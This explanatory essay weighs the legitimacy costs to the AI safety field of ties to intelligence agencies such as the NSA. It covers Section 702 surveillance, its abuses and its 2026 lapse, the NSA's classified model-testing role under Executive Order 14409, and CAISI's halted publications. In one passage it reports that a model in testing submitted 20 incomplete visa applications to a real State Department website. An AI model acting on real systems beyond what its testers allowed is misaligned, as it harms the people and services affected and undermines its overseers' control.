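# The legitimacy costs of allying AI safety with surveillance and intelligence agencies

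## The agencies, Section 702 and why AI safety wants their help

AI safety is the work of preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The field is a loose collection of researchers, advocacy groups, funders, safety teams inside AI companies and, since late 2023, public institutes. The US institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body that tests AI models. The field grew out of computer science, philosophy and philanthropy, and its members first worried that capable systems might act against their developers' intentions. Few of them had any background in counter-espionage.

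They came to want such a background largely because of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Whoever copies the weights can run the model, and can often retrain it until it stops refusing dangerous requests, so a single theft may undo much of a company's safety work. The thieves hardest to stop work for foreign states. A company sees what happens on its own network, whereas an intelligence agency, a state body that gathers secret information, may also see the hackers preparing. Foreign cyberattacks more generally are the other reason. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, can help an attacker find and exploit flaws in software, and the people who test models for this ability want to know what real attackers can already do. (Executive Order 14409 has since made a classified threshold of cyber capability part of US policy.)

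Five bodies matter most here. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps defend sensitive American networks. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits human sources abroad and analyses what they and others report. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) is a police force and the main domestic counter-intelligence service. The Director of National Intelligence coordinates these three and the other American intelligence agencies. GCHQ is the NSA's British counterpart and closest partner, and its National Cyber Security Centre advises British companies.

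*FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a US government fact sheet, credits Section 702 with contributing to 95 per cent of the FBI's technical reporting on cyber threats and 89 per cent of that on emerging technology. Outsiders cannot check those shares, and contributing to a report does not necessarily prevent a theft. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) gives a more concrete sign that interception is useful. Intelligence reports normally hide the names of Americans and American companies, but in 2025 the NSA revealed 24,487 such identities at other agencies' request, up from 12,873 the year before. The office attributes the rise to a single report about foreign hackers' attempts on critical infrastructure. Presumably somebody wanted to warn the victims, and an AI company would hope for the same help. But such warnings come from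 the interception that the agencies' critics object to, and an AI safety body that accepts them will find it hard to distance itself from that interception.

### How Section 702 works

Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978. Its ordinary rules require the government to show a judge probable cause to believe that each target is a foreign power or its agent. In 2008 Congress added Section 702, which lets the government target foreigners abroad without individual orders. Mother Jones describes the change as the retroactive legalisation of a wiretapping programme begun after the attacks of 11 September 2001. For 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence estimates 606 targets under individual orders and 349,823 under Section 702.

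An invented email exchange shows the steps. Anna, an American security engineer at an AI company in Boston, writes to Marek, a Georgian who rents out servers in Tbilisi. She asks whether one of his customers is probing her company's network. Marek replies that he might know, and names a price.

The process begins before anyone at the NSA has heard of Marek. Once a year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send a certification to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a panel of eleven federal judges. The certification describes the kinds of intelligence the agencies want, which cover foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since 2025, the drug trade. They also submit the rules for choosing targets, handling Americans' information and searching what the agencies collect. The judges approve the categories and rules for up to a year at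 a time, and the agencies choose the individual targets. The judges can refuse, as they did in February 2025 with the first drug certification, because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not spell out the stricter test that the statute sets for information about Americans. They approved a corrected version in April.

Now an NSA analyst suspects that Marek rents machines to a foreign service's hackers. She records why she believes that he is a foreigner outside the United States and that his account is likely to carry foreign intelligence. The government then directs his email provider, an American company, to hand over his messages. A provider that refuses risks a fine of $250,000 a day, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). In 2024 Congress extended this duty to almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for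 places such as hotels, homes and restaurants. That wording covers data centre operators and arguably some AI companies.

The government's database receives Anna's emails to Marek along with his replies. The government did not target Anna, and Section 702 forbids targeting her because she is an American. Officials call this incidental collection. Reason's *Trump Backs Section 702 Reauthorization After Once Calling To 'KILL FISA'* (2026) quotes Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, who rejects the term because capturing Americans' half of such conversations is predictable and valuable to the government. Anna's emails to her colleagues stay out of the database unless they pass through a target's account.

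Some months later, an FBI agent investigating a break-in at Anna's company searches the database for her email address. This is a US-person query, a search of Section 702 data for information about an American or a US resident. The agent must actively choose to include Section 702 data, write a justification, get approval from a supervisor or lawyer, and have reason to expect that the search will return foreign intelligence. Justice Department lawyers audit the query within 180 days, but no judge is involved. The procedure is the same whether the agent considers Anna the hackers' victim or their accomplice. Companies incorporated in the United States also legally count as US persons, so a search for an American AI company's name is a US-person query too.

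Most of the political fight is over this last step. Reformers want a judge to approve the search, since the FBI could not have read Anna's mail directly without a court order. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) reports that Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, argued against this before Congress in January 2026. He said that the agencies already hold the information lawfully and that requiring a further warrant would be a mistake where terrorism or espionage is at stake. Some judges have sided with the reformers. *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, by the pseudonymous essayist Locke Step, cites a 2019 federal appeals court ruling that treated a query as a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. A trial judge in Brooklyn later found the FBI's warrantless searches for one US resident's messages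 unconstitutional, but she did not exclude the evidence.

### What Edward Snowden disclosed

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish classified documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had copied and given to journalists. Section 702 was the law behind many of the disclosures, as Sledge (2026) notes in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, but several of the best-known programmes relied on other powers.

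| Programme | What the agencies took | Legal power |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk phone records | Numbers, times and lengths of calls by millions of Americans, without the content | Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act |
| PRISM | Targeted foreigners' emails, chats and files, from American internet companies | Section 702 |
| Upstream | Targeted foreigners' communications, from the cables that carry internet traffic | Section 702 |
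| MUSCULAR | Traffic between Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad, in a joint operation of the NSA and GCHQ | On the American side, Executive Order 12333, the president's general order on intelligence |
| Tempora | Traffic on undersea cables that land in Britain, which GCHQ copied and stored for a time | Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 |

The phone records caused the most anger in the United States, because the NSA collected them in bulk, including those of people not suspected of anything. Section 702 does not permit bulk collection in that sense, because an analyst has to justify each target. In May 2015 a federal appeals court held that the phone records programme went beyond what Congress had authorised, and a month later Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act. Under the Act, the phone companies kept the records and the government had to request them using specific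 search terms. People who distrust the NSA today because of the phone records are therefore thinking of a programme that no longer exists. The Act also required the agencies to publish yearly statistics on their surveillance.

The changes for foreigners came by presidential order. Barack Obama's 2014 directive extended some privacy protection to people of any nationality, and Joe Biden's Executive Order 14086 of 2022 added safeguards and a body to hear complaints from residents of qualifying countries. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 set out GCHQ's bulk powers explicitly and required judges to approve the warrants. European courts later found fault with both American and British practice.

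Section 702 itself survived. Congress has always given it an expiry date and has usually used renewals to amend it, as the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* explains. The 2018 renewal added formal rules on queries, and the 2024 renewal added many more. A warrant requirement came closest to passing in 2024, when an amendment failed in the House on a 212–212 tie.

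### Documented abuses

The abuses on record since then mostly concern queries. The largest number comes from a surveillance court opinion of April 2022, which the government released a year later. According to Locke Step, the court counted more than 278,000 improper FBI searches, including searches for people arrested during the George Floyd protests of 2020, suspects in the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021, and 19,000 donors to a single congressional campaign. Locke Step is arguing for a warrant and has every reason to choose the worst cases, but Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026) supports the outline of this account. It also reports extensive misuse in declassified court opinions, with the protests and 6 January as examples. The targets came from both left and right, which partly explains why the law has opponents on both sides.

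The number of searches has since fallen steeply. The government's fact sheet gives these totals for the FBI's US-person queries:

| Year | FBI US-person queries |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

These totals include proper searches, so dividing the 278,000 violations by them would not give an error rate. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence attributes the low recent figures to technical controls, internal policy and the caution of individual agents under the 2024 law. That seems plausible, because agents must now opt in to the data and put their reasons in writing. But a fall in volume is weak evidence of how many of the remaining searches break the rules, and the number of searches rose by a third in the last year. The 2024 law also barred searches solely for evidence of a crime, except in emergencies or to meet the duty to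 disclose material to defendants. Searches under the disclosure exception rose from 113 to 1,081 in 2025. The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center also search the data, and together they used 7,724 US-person search terms that year.

### The lapse of June 2026 and the fight over renewal

The 2024 law ran out on 20 April 2026. That month the Republican leaders of the House failed to pass either a five-year or an 18-month extension, because privacy-minded members of their own party voted with most Democrats, and Congress bought time with one extension of ten days and another of 45. The House did pass a three-year renewal on 29 April, by 235 votes to 191, but had joined it to a ban on a digital dollar. The Senate refused to take it up in June, by 47 to 52, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

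Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing regulator known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Democrats who had defended Section 702 for years said they would not renew it while he was in line for the post. On 11 June the House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198. According to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026), seven Democrats voted for it and 19 Republicans against. Section 702 lapsed at the end of the following day, for the first time since its initial expiry became an issue in Congress.

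It had never done so before, as the privacy group EPIC noted in *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026).

Collection continued despite the lapse. The surveillance court had approved a new certification in March 2026, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains why this is enough for now. Under the law's transition rules, existing orders and directives to companies stay in force until they expire, on 17 March 2027 at the latest, and the companies remain protected from lawsuits until then. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned in June that no court had tested this reading. In a similar case in 2008, however, the surveillance court upheld directives issued under an earlier law that had expired, and lawyers at the Brennan Center, which campaigns for reform,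 regard the companies' duty to comply as settled. Jay Clayton, by then Director of National Intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in collection, though he wanted a prompt renewal in case companies began to refuse.

The Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Supporters of the law have therefore pressed the outgoing Congress to renew it before then. The Attorney General, the CIA Director and Clayton wrote jointly to ask for renewal, and Himes told The Hill that "it's going to be a very different 702" if the decision waits until next year. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told Politico the method would be to attach the renewal to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence bill that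 Congress almost always passes. More than 25 civil-society groups objected on 12 November that this would deny members a proper debate and a vote on warrants. Senator Dick Durbin, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, doubted that any renewal could pass in time.

Congress had not renewed Section 702 by early December 2026. The anoni.net community's summary of 4 December, *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), said that negotiators had not decided as of 18 November whether to include it in the defence bill, and gave no later news. Its fate this winter may depend on disputes unrelated to surveillance, because the defence bill itself might not pass. According to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026), some lawmakers feared that the bill would fail for the first time in decades, over the war with Iran and a budget of more than $1 trillion,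 and negotiators were considering whether to join the bill to the government funding measure due by 11 December.

If Congress does nothing, the agencies will generally need individual court orders once the certification expires. Two senior Republican senators have asked the administration to prepare an executive order to fill the gap if necessary, under which some of the surveillance would rest on presidential authority alone. An AI company or institute that signs an agreement with the NSA in the meantime does so without knowing what rules will govern the agency's searches by the spring.

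### Legitimacy and legitimacy cost

Legitimacy is an audience's acceptance that a body deserves trust and cooperation. An unpopular body can still be legitimate. Few people enjoy dealing with a tax office, but most people file their returns and would think it wrong to obstruct its work. A programme can also lose legitimacy before a court rules against it. The surveillance court repeatedly approved the bulk collection of phone records from 2006, but the programme lost much of its public acceptance in 2013, two years before an appeals court found it unlawful.

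The vote of 11 June shows that a surveillance programme's legitimacy can change a great deal even when the law does not. The bill before the House made no changes to Section 702. Many of the Republicans who opposed it objected to searches without a warrant, as they had for years. The Democrats' new objection was to Pulte, who would oversee the database. Himes, one of the programme's firmest defenders, compared his access to "a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old". By November, with Clayton in the post, Himes was urging renewal again. A partner of the agencies has no say in such appointments, but they may damage its standing.

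Acceptance also has to be judged separately for each audience. A warrant requirement would meet the main demand of American civil-liberties groups but would not protect a user in Berlin or Taipei, because the proposed warrant covers only searches for Americans' communications.

A legitimacy cost is the trust, cooperation or standing that the AI safety field loses with an audience because of a tie to an intelligence agency. A tie is any working relation between part of the field and an agency, whether the field chose it or a government imposed it. If a campaigner already distrusted AI companies over copyright or labour, that distrust does not count, because a tie with the NSA did not cause it. Losses are easiest to see in what people do, such as when a civil-liberties group declines to support a safety bill, a foreign institute withholds its test results, or an engineer resigns.

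The damage to legitimacy can also stay hidden for years. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026), which defends Section 702, describes the Snowden disclosures as probably the last time surveillance powers were a subject of mainstream national conversation. Most people are not paying attention, so a quiet arrangement with an agency may do almost no damage at first. The internet companies named in the PRISM documents were in that position until June 2013, when they had to explain to customers around the world a relationship that the law had forbidden them to discuss.

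## Identifying the tie: from threat briefings to agency control of model testing

Newspapers first reported that PRISM gave the NSA direct access to the servers of Google, Facebook and other companies. The arrangement was narrower, but the companies could not give the details that would have made their denials convincing. An AI company or institute considering work with an agency should be able to describe the relationship more precisely than those companies could, preferably before journalists report on it.

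The description of a tie has to cover what the agency sees, what it decides and how much outsiders can learn. The ties below are ordered roughly from lightest to heaviest on those three criteria.

| Tie | What the agency sees | What the agency decides | What outsiders can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat briefings | Who attends and what they ask | What to tell them | That briefings take place, rarely their content |
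| Shared vulnerabilities | Flaws in software, often before a repair exists | Possibly which flaws to repair first | The repairs, once they are out |
| Former officials in senior posts | Nothing by right | Nothing by right | The appointment |
| Joint testing through a civilian institute | Test results and sometimes the model | Part of the test design | Whatever the institute publishes |
| Agency control of testing | The model, before release | The tests and the threshold | Whatever the agency releases |
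| An intelligence chief leading AI policy | Potentially reports from the whole industry | What advice reaches the president | Official statements |

### Briefings, vulnerabilities and former officials

Threat briefings require the least of the recipient. Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 told agencies to give AI developers timely information about foreign operations against them. Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, of 5 June 2026, goes further. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it directs the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA, among others, to work with industry on the security of data centres and AI technology. That could mean sharing information, joint testing or technical support, so a company that agrees to "work with" the NSA's AI Security Center should ask which of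 these it has agreed to. Even a plain briefing can give the agency information about the company, because an engineer who asks whether a certain group has attacked a certain storage system reveals what her company uses.

Some of the agencies' advice requires no tie to them. On 16 October 2026, the NSA and two civilian bodies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published voluntary practices for handling incidents during model training. Anyone can read these practices without telling the NSA anything. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) treats incident reporting as a foundation for regulation.

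Sharing vulnerabilities gives the agency something of value. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Members of the clearinghouse, called GOLD EAGLE, are to find and confirm software flaws, avoid duplicating each other's searches and prioritize the release of fixes.

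All of that work is defensive, but the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, and a flaw is most useful for that before it is fixed. The agency kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years, and reportedly warned Microsoft only after learning that the tool that exploited it had been stolen. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, and unknown hackers published the tool in April. A month later, the WannaCry ransomware used it to disable computers around the world that didn't have the fix. The order has no rule against the NSA keeping secret the flaws it learns of through the clearinghouse, and a company that contributes should ask for one.

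Appointing a former official gives the agency no formal power, but it can provoke more anger than any other tie. In June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who directed the NSA until that February, to its board and the board's safety and security committee. OpenAI cited his knowledge of cybersecurity. Edward Snowden told his followers on X never to trust OpenAI or its products, and called the appointment "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on Earth".

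Snowden offered no evidence of an arrangement between OpenAI and the NSA, and Nakasone, as a retired director, has no authority to make one. But Nakasone's record still gave critics a reason to object. As director, he had urged Congress to renew Section 702, and in December 2023 he confirmed in a letter to Senator Ron Wyden that the NSA bought records of Americans' internet traffic from commercial brokers. Someone who thinks those practices are wrong can reasonably doubt his judgement at a company that holds hundreds of millions of people's private conversations.

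According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became interim director of Britain's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) in September 2025. Unlike a board member, an interim director runs an institute from day to day, but the appointment seems to have attracted far less notice than Nakasone's. Public reaction is therefore a poor guide to how much influence a tie brings.

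### Testing through a civilian institute

Joint testing brings intelligence agencies closer to the models. In November 2024 the US institute that later became CAISI set up and chaired a task force on AI and national security. The NSA, the Energy Department's laboratories and several other bodies joined. The British institute works similarly with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre.

This is a civilian channel, in which a non-intelligence body stands between the AI safety field and the intelligence agencies. The agency contributes what it knows about real attackers, while the institute deals with the company, runs or supervises the tests, and decides what to publish. In late 2024, for example, the American and British institutes published joint reports on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

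The protection depends on the institute's independence. If the agency sets the tests and somebody else decides what the institute may publish, outsiders have much less reason to trust the institute, even if it is still civilian in name. American policy moved in that direction in June 2026.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump planned to sign an AI security order on 21 May with executives present, but called off the event because he disliked parts of the text. The version he signed twelve days later shortened the government's preview of new models from 90 days to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers frontier models. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to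 build two things.

One is a classified benchmarking process that tests how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. A model that passes the threshold in this process becomes a covered frontier model. The Director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and Pentagon officials. Read strictly, the phrase refers to the threshold, but most commentators think it also includes the verdict on each model. The difference is small in practice, because whoever sets a secret threshold largely controls the verdicts. The agencies share the results with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

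The order does not mention CAISI. NIST, its parent body, has a consulting role in the general design of the scheme, but the NSA Director is not required to consult it on the determination.

The other is a voluntary framework for developers, with three parts:

- A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered.
- It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
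- It can work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to the partners, though some news reports described them as the period before public release. The government therefore sees the model first, the partners second and the public last. Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use, which the order leaves to the framework.

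Section 3(c) of the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Another clause states that the order gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. The White House also insisted that it was not overseeing all new models, and said such oversight would chill free speech and innovation.

Critics have focused on what remains compulsory. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, pointed out that a developer can decline the programme but not the designation, which rests on a benchmark the developer cannot see or contest. The wording supports him, since nothing in it makes the designation depend on the developer's consent. But the NSA can hardly test an unreleased model that nobody has given it. Refusal therefore matters most before release and little afterwards, when the agency can use the model like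 any other customer.

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought the order was a step in the right direction. But Republic World's *Trump Signs AI Security Order Targeting Frontier Labs, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google* quotes him as saying that giving the NSA Director so much discretion set a "dangerous precedent", because the government could use the policy against companies it is fighting with, such as Anthropic. Officials can also stop a release in other ways, and a company deciding whether to volunteer knows this. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and Transformer describes export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and a delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

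### The framework nobody outside can read

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that on 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was complete and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. It adds that the government had classified the benchmarks and thresholds but not the framework itself, which was still unpublished.

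Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against the abuse of executive power, requested the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. It then sued, as Allen (2026) announced on its behalf in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The complaint refers to a "secret de facto regulatory regime", as quoted in Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. In mid-September the government produced 132 pages and blacked out nearly all of them. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little from them except that two White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions.

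The group then narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, the identity of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the scheme. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused all four. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index of withheld documents, which lists 30 records totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal from the letter and adds that the administration had reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September.

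One entry in the index is a seven-page document of 31 July entitled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government cites three legal exemptions to withhold it. Exemption 1 protects classified information, which seems to conflict with Constantin's report that the framework was unclassified. Perhaps only some passages are classified, or officials classified it later. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. Exemption 5 mainly covers internal deliberations and legal advice. Courts do not usually let an agency use it to hide a policy it has adopted, so a judge may yet order part of the text released.

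The missing pages matter for judging a tie because the order left the rules on use to them. Outsiders do not know whether the NSA may keep a copy of a model after the 30 days, or use an unreleased model to find flaws for its own operations, though the companies that reviewed the draft may. A safety group that publicly endorses the framework would be endorsing terms it has not read. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer on the case, called secret rules of this kind "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and said they also invite mistakes that more openness could prevent.

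### CAISI stops publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies put the order into effect. The report, syndicated in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, who identified Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials. CAISI continued to test models internally and work with other agencies. The sources also said the White House had made CAISI take down an announcement of its work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

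Accounts of the halt often mention some 40 evaluations, but they differ on whether CAISI had published them or only completed them. The second is much more likely, though the Journal gives no number. CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to models before release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Only a handful of evaluations are easy to find publicly. Senator Budd's office (2026), in a letter protesting the halt, cites two, both of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The instruction therefore ended a small amount of public reporting, and most of CAISI's testing had never been public.

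The loss is still serious for legitimacy because the reports were the part of the work that outsiders could check. The Journal cites analysts who doubt that findings will keep reaching the public and other researchers if security agencies gain more control over the work. Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, praised the NSA's expertise in his letter of 26 June and asked that CAISI work alongside it and publish where possible. OpenAI had already asked for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. Neither Budd nor OpenAI wanted the NSA removed from testing.

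The halt has lasted well beyond the order's 60 days. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, found that CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, was still not publishing and had no permanent director. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials would alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president might bring the centre money and influence.

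CAISI may now depend on other bodies as well as the NSA. Anyone who works with CAISI, or cites it as a civilian safeguard, has to ask who receives its results and who can stop their publication. If a White House office can block publication, a campaigner worried about political interference will be no more reassured than if the NSA could.

### An intelligence chief in charge of AI policy

On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. The Force is also supposed to consult consumers,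 public interest groups, religious organisations and companies.

The Super Intelligence Force met formally for the first time on 15 October and adopted a charter. It has 120 days to send the president its recommendations on overseeing AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts those days from that meeting, which puts the deadline at about 12 February 2027. The Force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks and the control of models. According to the White House, the Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

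The Force's first case involved Anthropic, which disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the real State Department website. The Force's leaders responded by warning companies that they would not tolerate late notification. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, is designing the system companies will use to report breaches, hacks and similar incidents. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Clayton said on 17 October that Americans wanted to know the government was "the cop on the beat", and that the Force was considering making incident reports mandatory. On 5 November the Justice Department set up its own task force to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes Attorney General Todd Blanche on the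 department's partnership with Clayton.

The strength of this intelligence tie is open to question. Clayton made his career in securities law and has been a financial regulator and prosecutor, and he does not run the NSA day to day in his present post. Sending the Force an incident report also does not make a company part of a surveillance programme. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, found that Clayton had so far been received mostly positively in Washington, with a focus on using current law to make companies behave responsibly. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, supported the Force's purpose in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*.

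However, it will have trouble explaining that to an audience that distrusts the agencies. The Force's chair also spent November asking Congress to renew Section 702. No public rule limits how he may use what he learns about AI companies in one post when he is working in the other. Publishing such a rule would put little burden on the Force and would give companies something to cite.

### Chosen ties, imposed ties and what refusal can achieve

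The simplest test of whether a tie is chosen or imposed is whether it would end if the organisation refused. OpenAI could have left Nakasone off its board. A company can skip a briefing, stay out of GOLD EAGLE and decline to share an unreleased model. But it cannot stop the NSA Director from setting a threshold, and it will have to file incident reports if the Force makes them mandatory. CAISI cannot refuse instructions from the White House, although its employees can resign.

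Executive Order 14409 places no duties on AI safety nonprofits, but a nonprofit that has spent years arguing for government testing of frontier models may find that the government has now given much of that testing to the NSA. Critics can fairly ask whether this is what the nonprofit wanted. They may also call it the NSA's partner, which would be unfair, but the loss of trust is a legitimacy cost whether or not the criticism is fair.

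An organization can also become tied to an intelligence agency through its clients' contracts. Suppose a nonprofit tests models for hacking ability and has never spoken to an intelligence agency. One of its clients joins the federal framework and hands over the nonprofit's results along with the model. If a reporter asks whether the nonprofit works with the NSA, answering "no" would be misleading about where its work went, even though it signed nothing with the agency. The nonprofit may not know its results were shared if the framework forbids the client to say so. It can address this in advance with contracts that specify who may receive its results and require clients to notify it when they pass them on.

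A company's consent to testing can also become outdated. Anthropic and OpenAI first gave test access to a civilian institute that published some of its findings. The same institute now publishes nothing and answers, at least informally, to the White House. A company that agreed to the earlier arrangement has not necessarily agreed to the present one, and each change of management or reporting line is a reason to review the agreement.

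Refusing an imposed tie will not end it, nor will it remove the cyber threshold from the NSA's control or put CAISI's reports back online. Refusal may even make matters worse if the most careful developers are the ones that stay away, because the Congressional Research Service expects gaps in coverage wherever major companies decline to take part. Londoño's worry about retaliation also applies here, though more to a company that needs permission to export its models than to a research group with few dealings with the government.

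Refusal can still limit how far a tie extends. OpenAI excluded intelligence agencies from its Pentagon contract, and a researcher can decline to help design a classified benchmark while continuing to publish open tests. Refusal also leaves a record. A group that turned down the NSA in writing, and said so at the time, can later show a sceptical civil-liberties lawyer evidence of its intentions. The group can also oppose the arrangement from outside, as Protect Democracy has done in court.

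Perhaps most usefully, an organisation that stays out can help build an alternative. In November a panel appointed by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended that the state license independent auditors to test AI models, and consider assigning them to companies itself. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, who told a state hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies that hire them. State assignment would relieve some of that pressure without involving an intelligence agency. These are still proposals, and legislators cannot introduce new bills until 7 December. The auditors would also lack the agencies' secret knowledge of foreign attackers, though the value of that knowledge is uncertain.

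## Estimating the security gain over civilian alternatives

The value of an agency's secret knowledge depends on what else is available. An AI company can hire a security firm, call the FBI or redesign its own servers, so someone weighing a tie to an agency needs to estimate the marginal gain, which is the security the tie adds beyond the best alternative. Suppose a good private firm would stop 80 of 100 serious attempts to steal a company's model weights, and the firm and the NSA together would stop 84. The marginal gain is four more attempts stopped, even if the NSA helped with 30 of the 84.

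The NSA watches foreign hackers whether or not an AI company has an agreement with it. If it learned that China was about to copy a frontier model, somebody in the government would very probably warn the company, since the government also wants to keep China from getting the model. The security gain from an agreement therefore includes only what would not have happened without it. For instance, the warning may arrive sooner, or include classified details because some of the company's employees hold security clearances.

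### What an agency can add

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) lists what the government is prepared to offer. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until early October, to form partnerships with willing companies. Besides shared intelligence, joint testing and technical support, the partnerships may include personnel vetting and joint research. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*, reports that the FBI and the intelligence director's office are to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier companies. The memorandum uses that phrase in connection with getting the newest models to national security staff, so a company that seeks help with security may also end up discussing the sale of its models to the government.

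Advance warning is the agencies' clearest advantage, because no private firm can lawfully read the mail of someone like Marek, the invented server owner in Tbilisi. One of his customers might write to ask for a web address that closely resembles the login page of Anna's company. An NSA analyst reading Marek's mail recognises the name, the FBI calls Anna, and she prevents the theft by blocking the address and replacing the passwords of everyone who can reach the weights. But the customer may never name his target in a message the NSA can read, the analyst may miss it, or the agency may hold the warning back to protect its source.

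Attribution, or identifying who is behind an intrusion, usually comes too late to stop the first theft, but it helps against the next one. If the intruder works for a foreign service rather than a criminal gang, the company should expect another attempt and look for hidden access left behind. Prosecutors may also bring charges. Security firms attribute attacks too, by comparing the software and servers that hackers use, and they often publish their reasoning. An intelligence agency can sometimes confirm who was responsible from the hackers' own messages.

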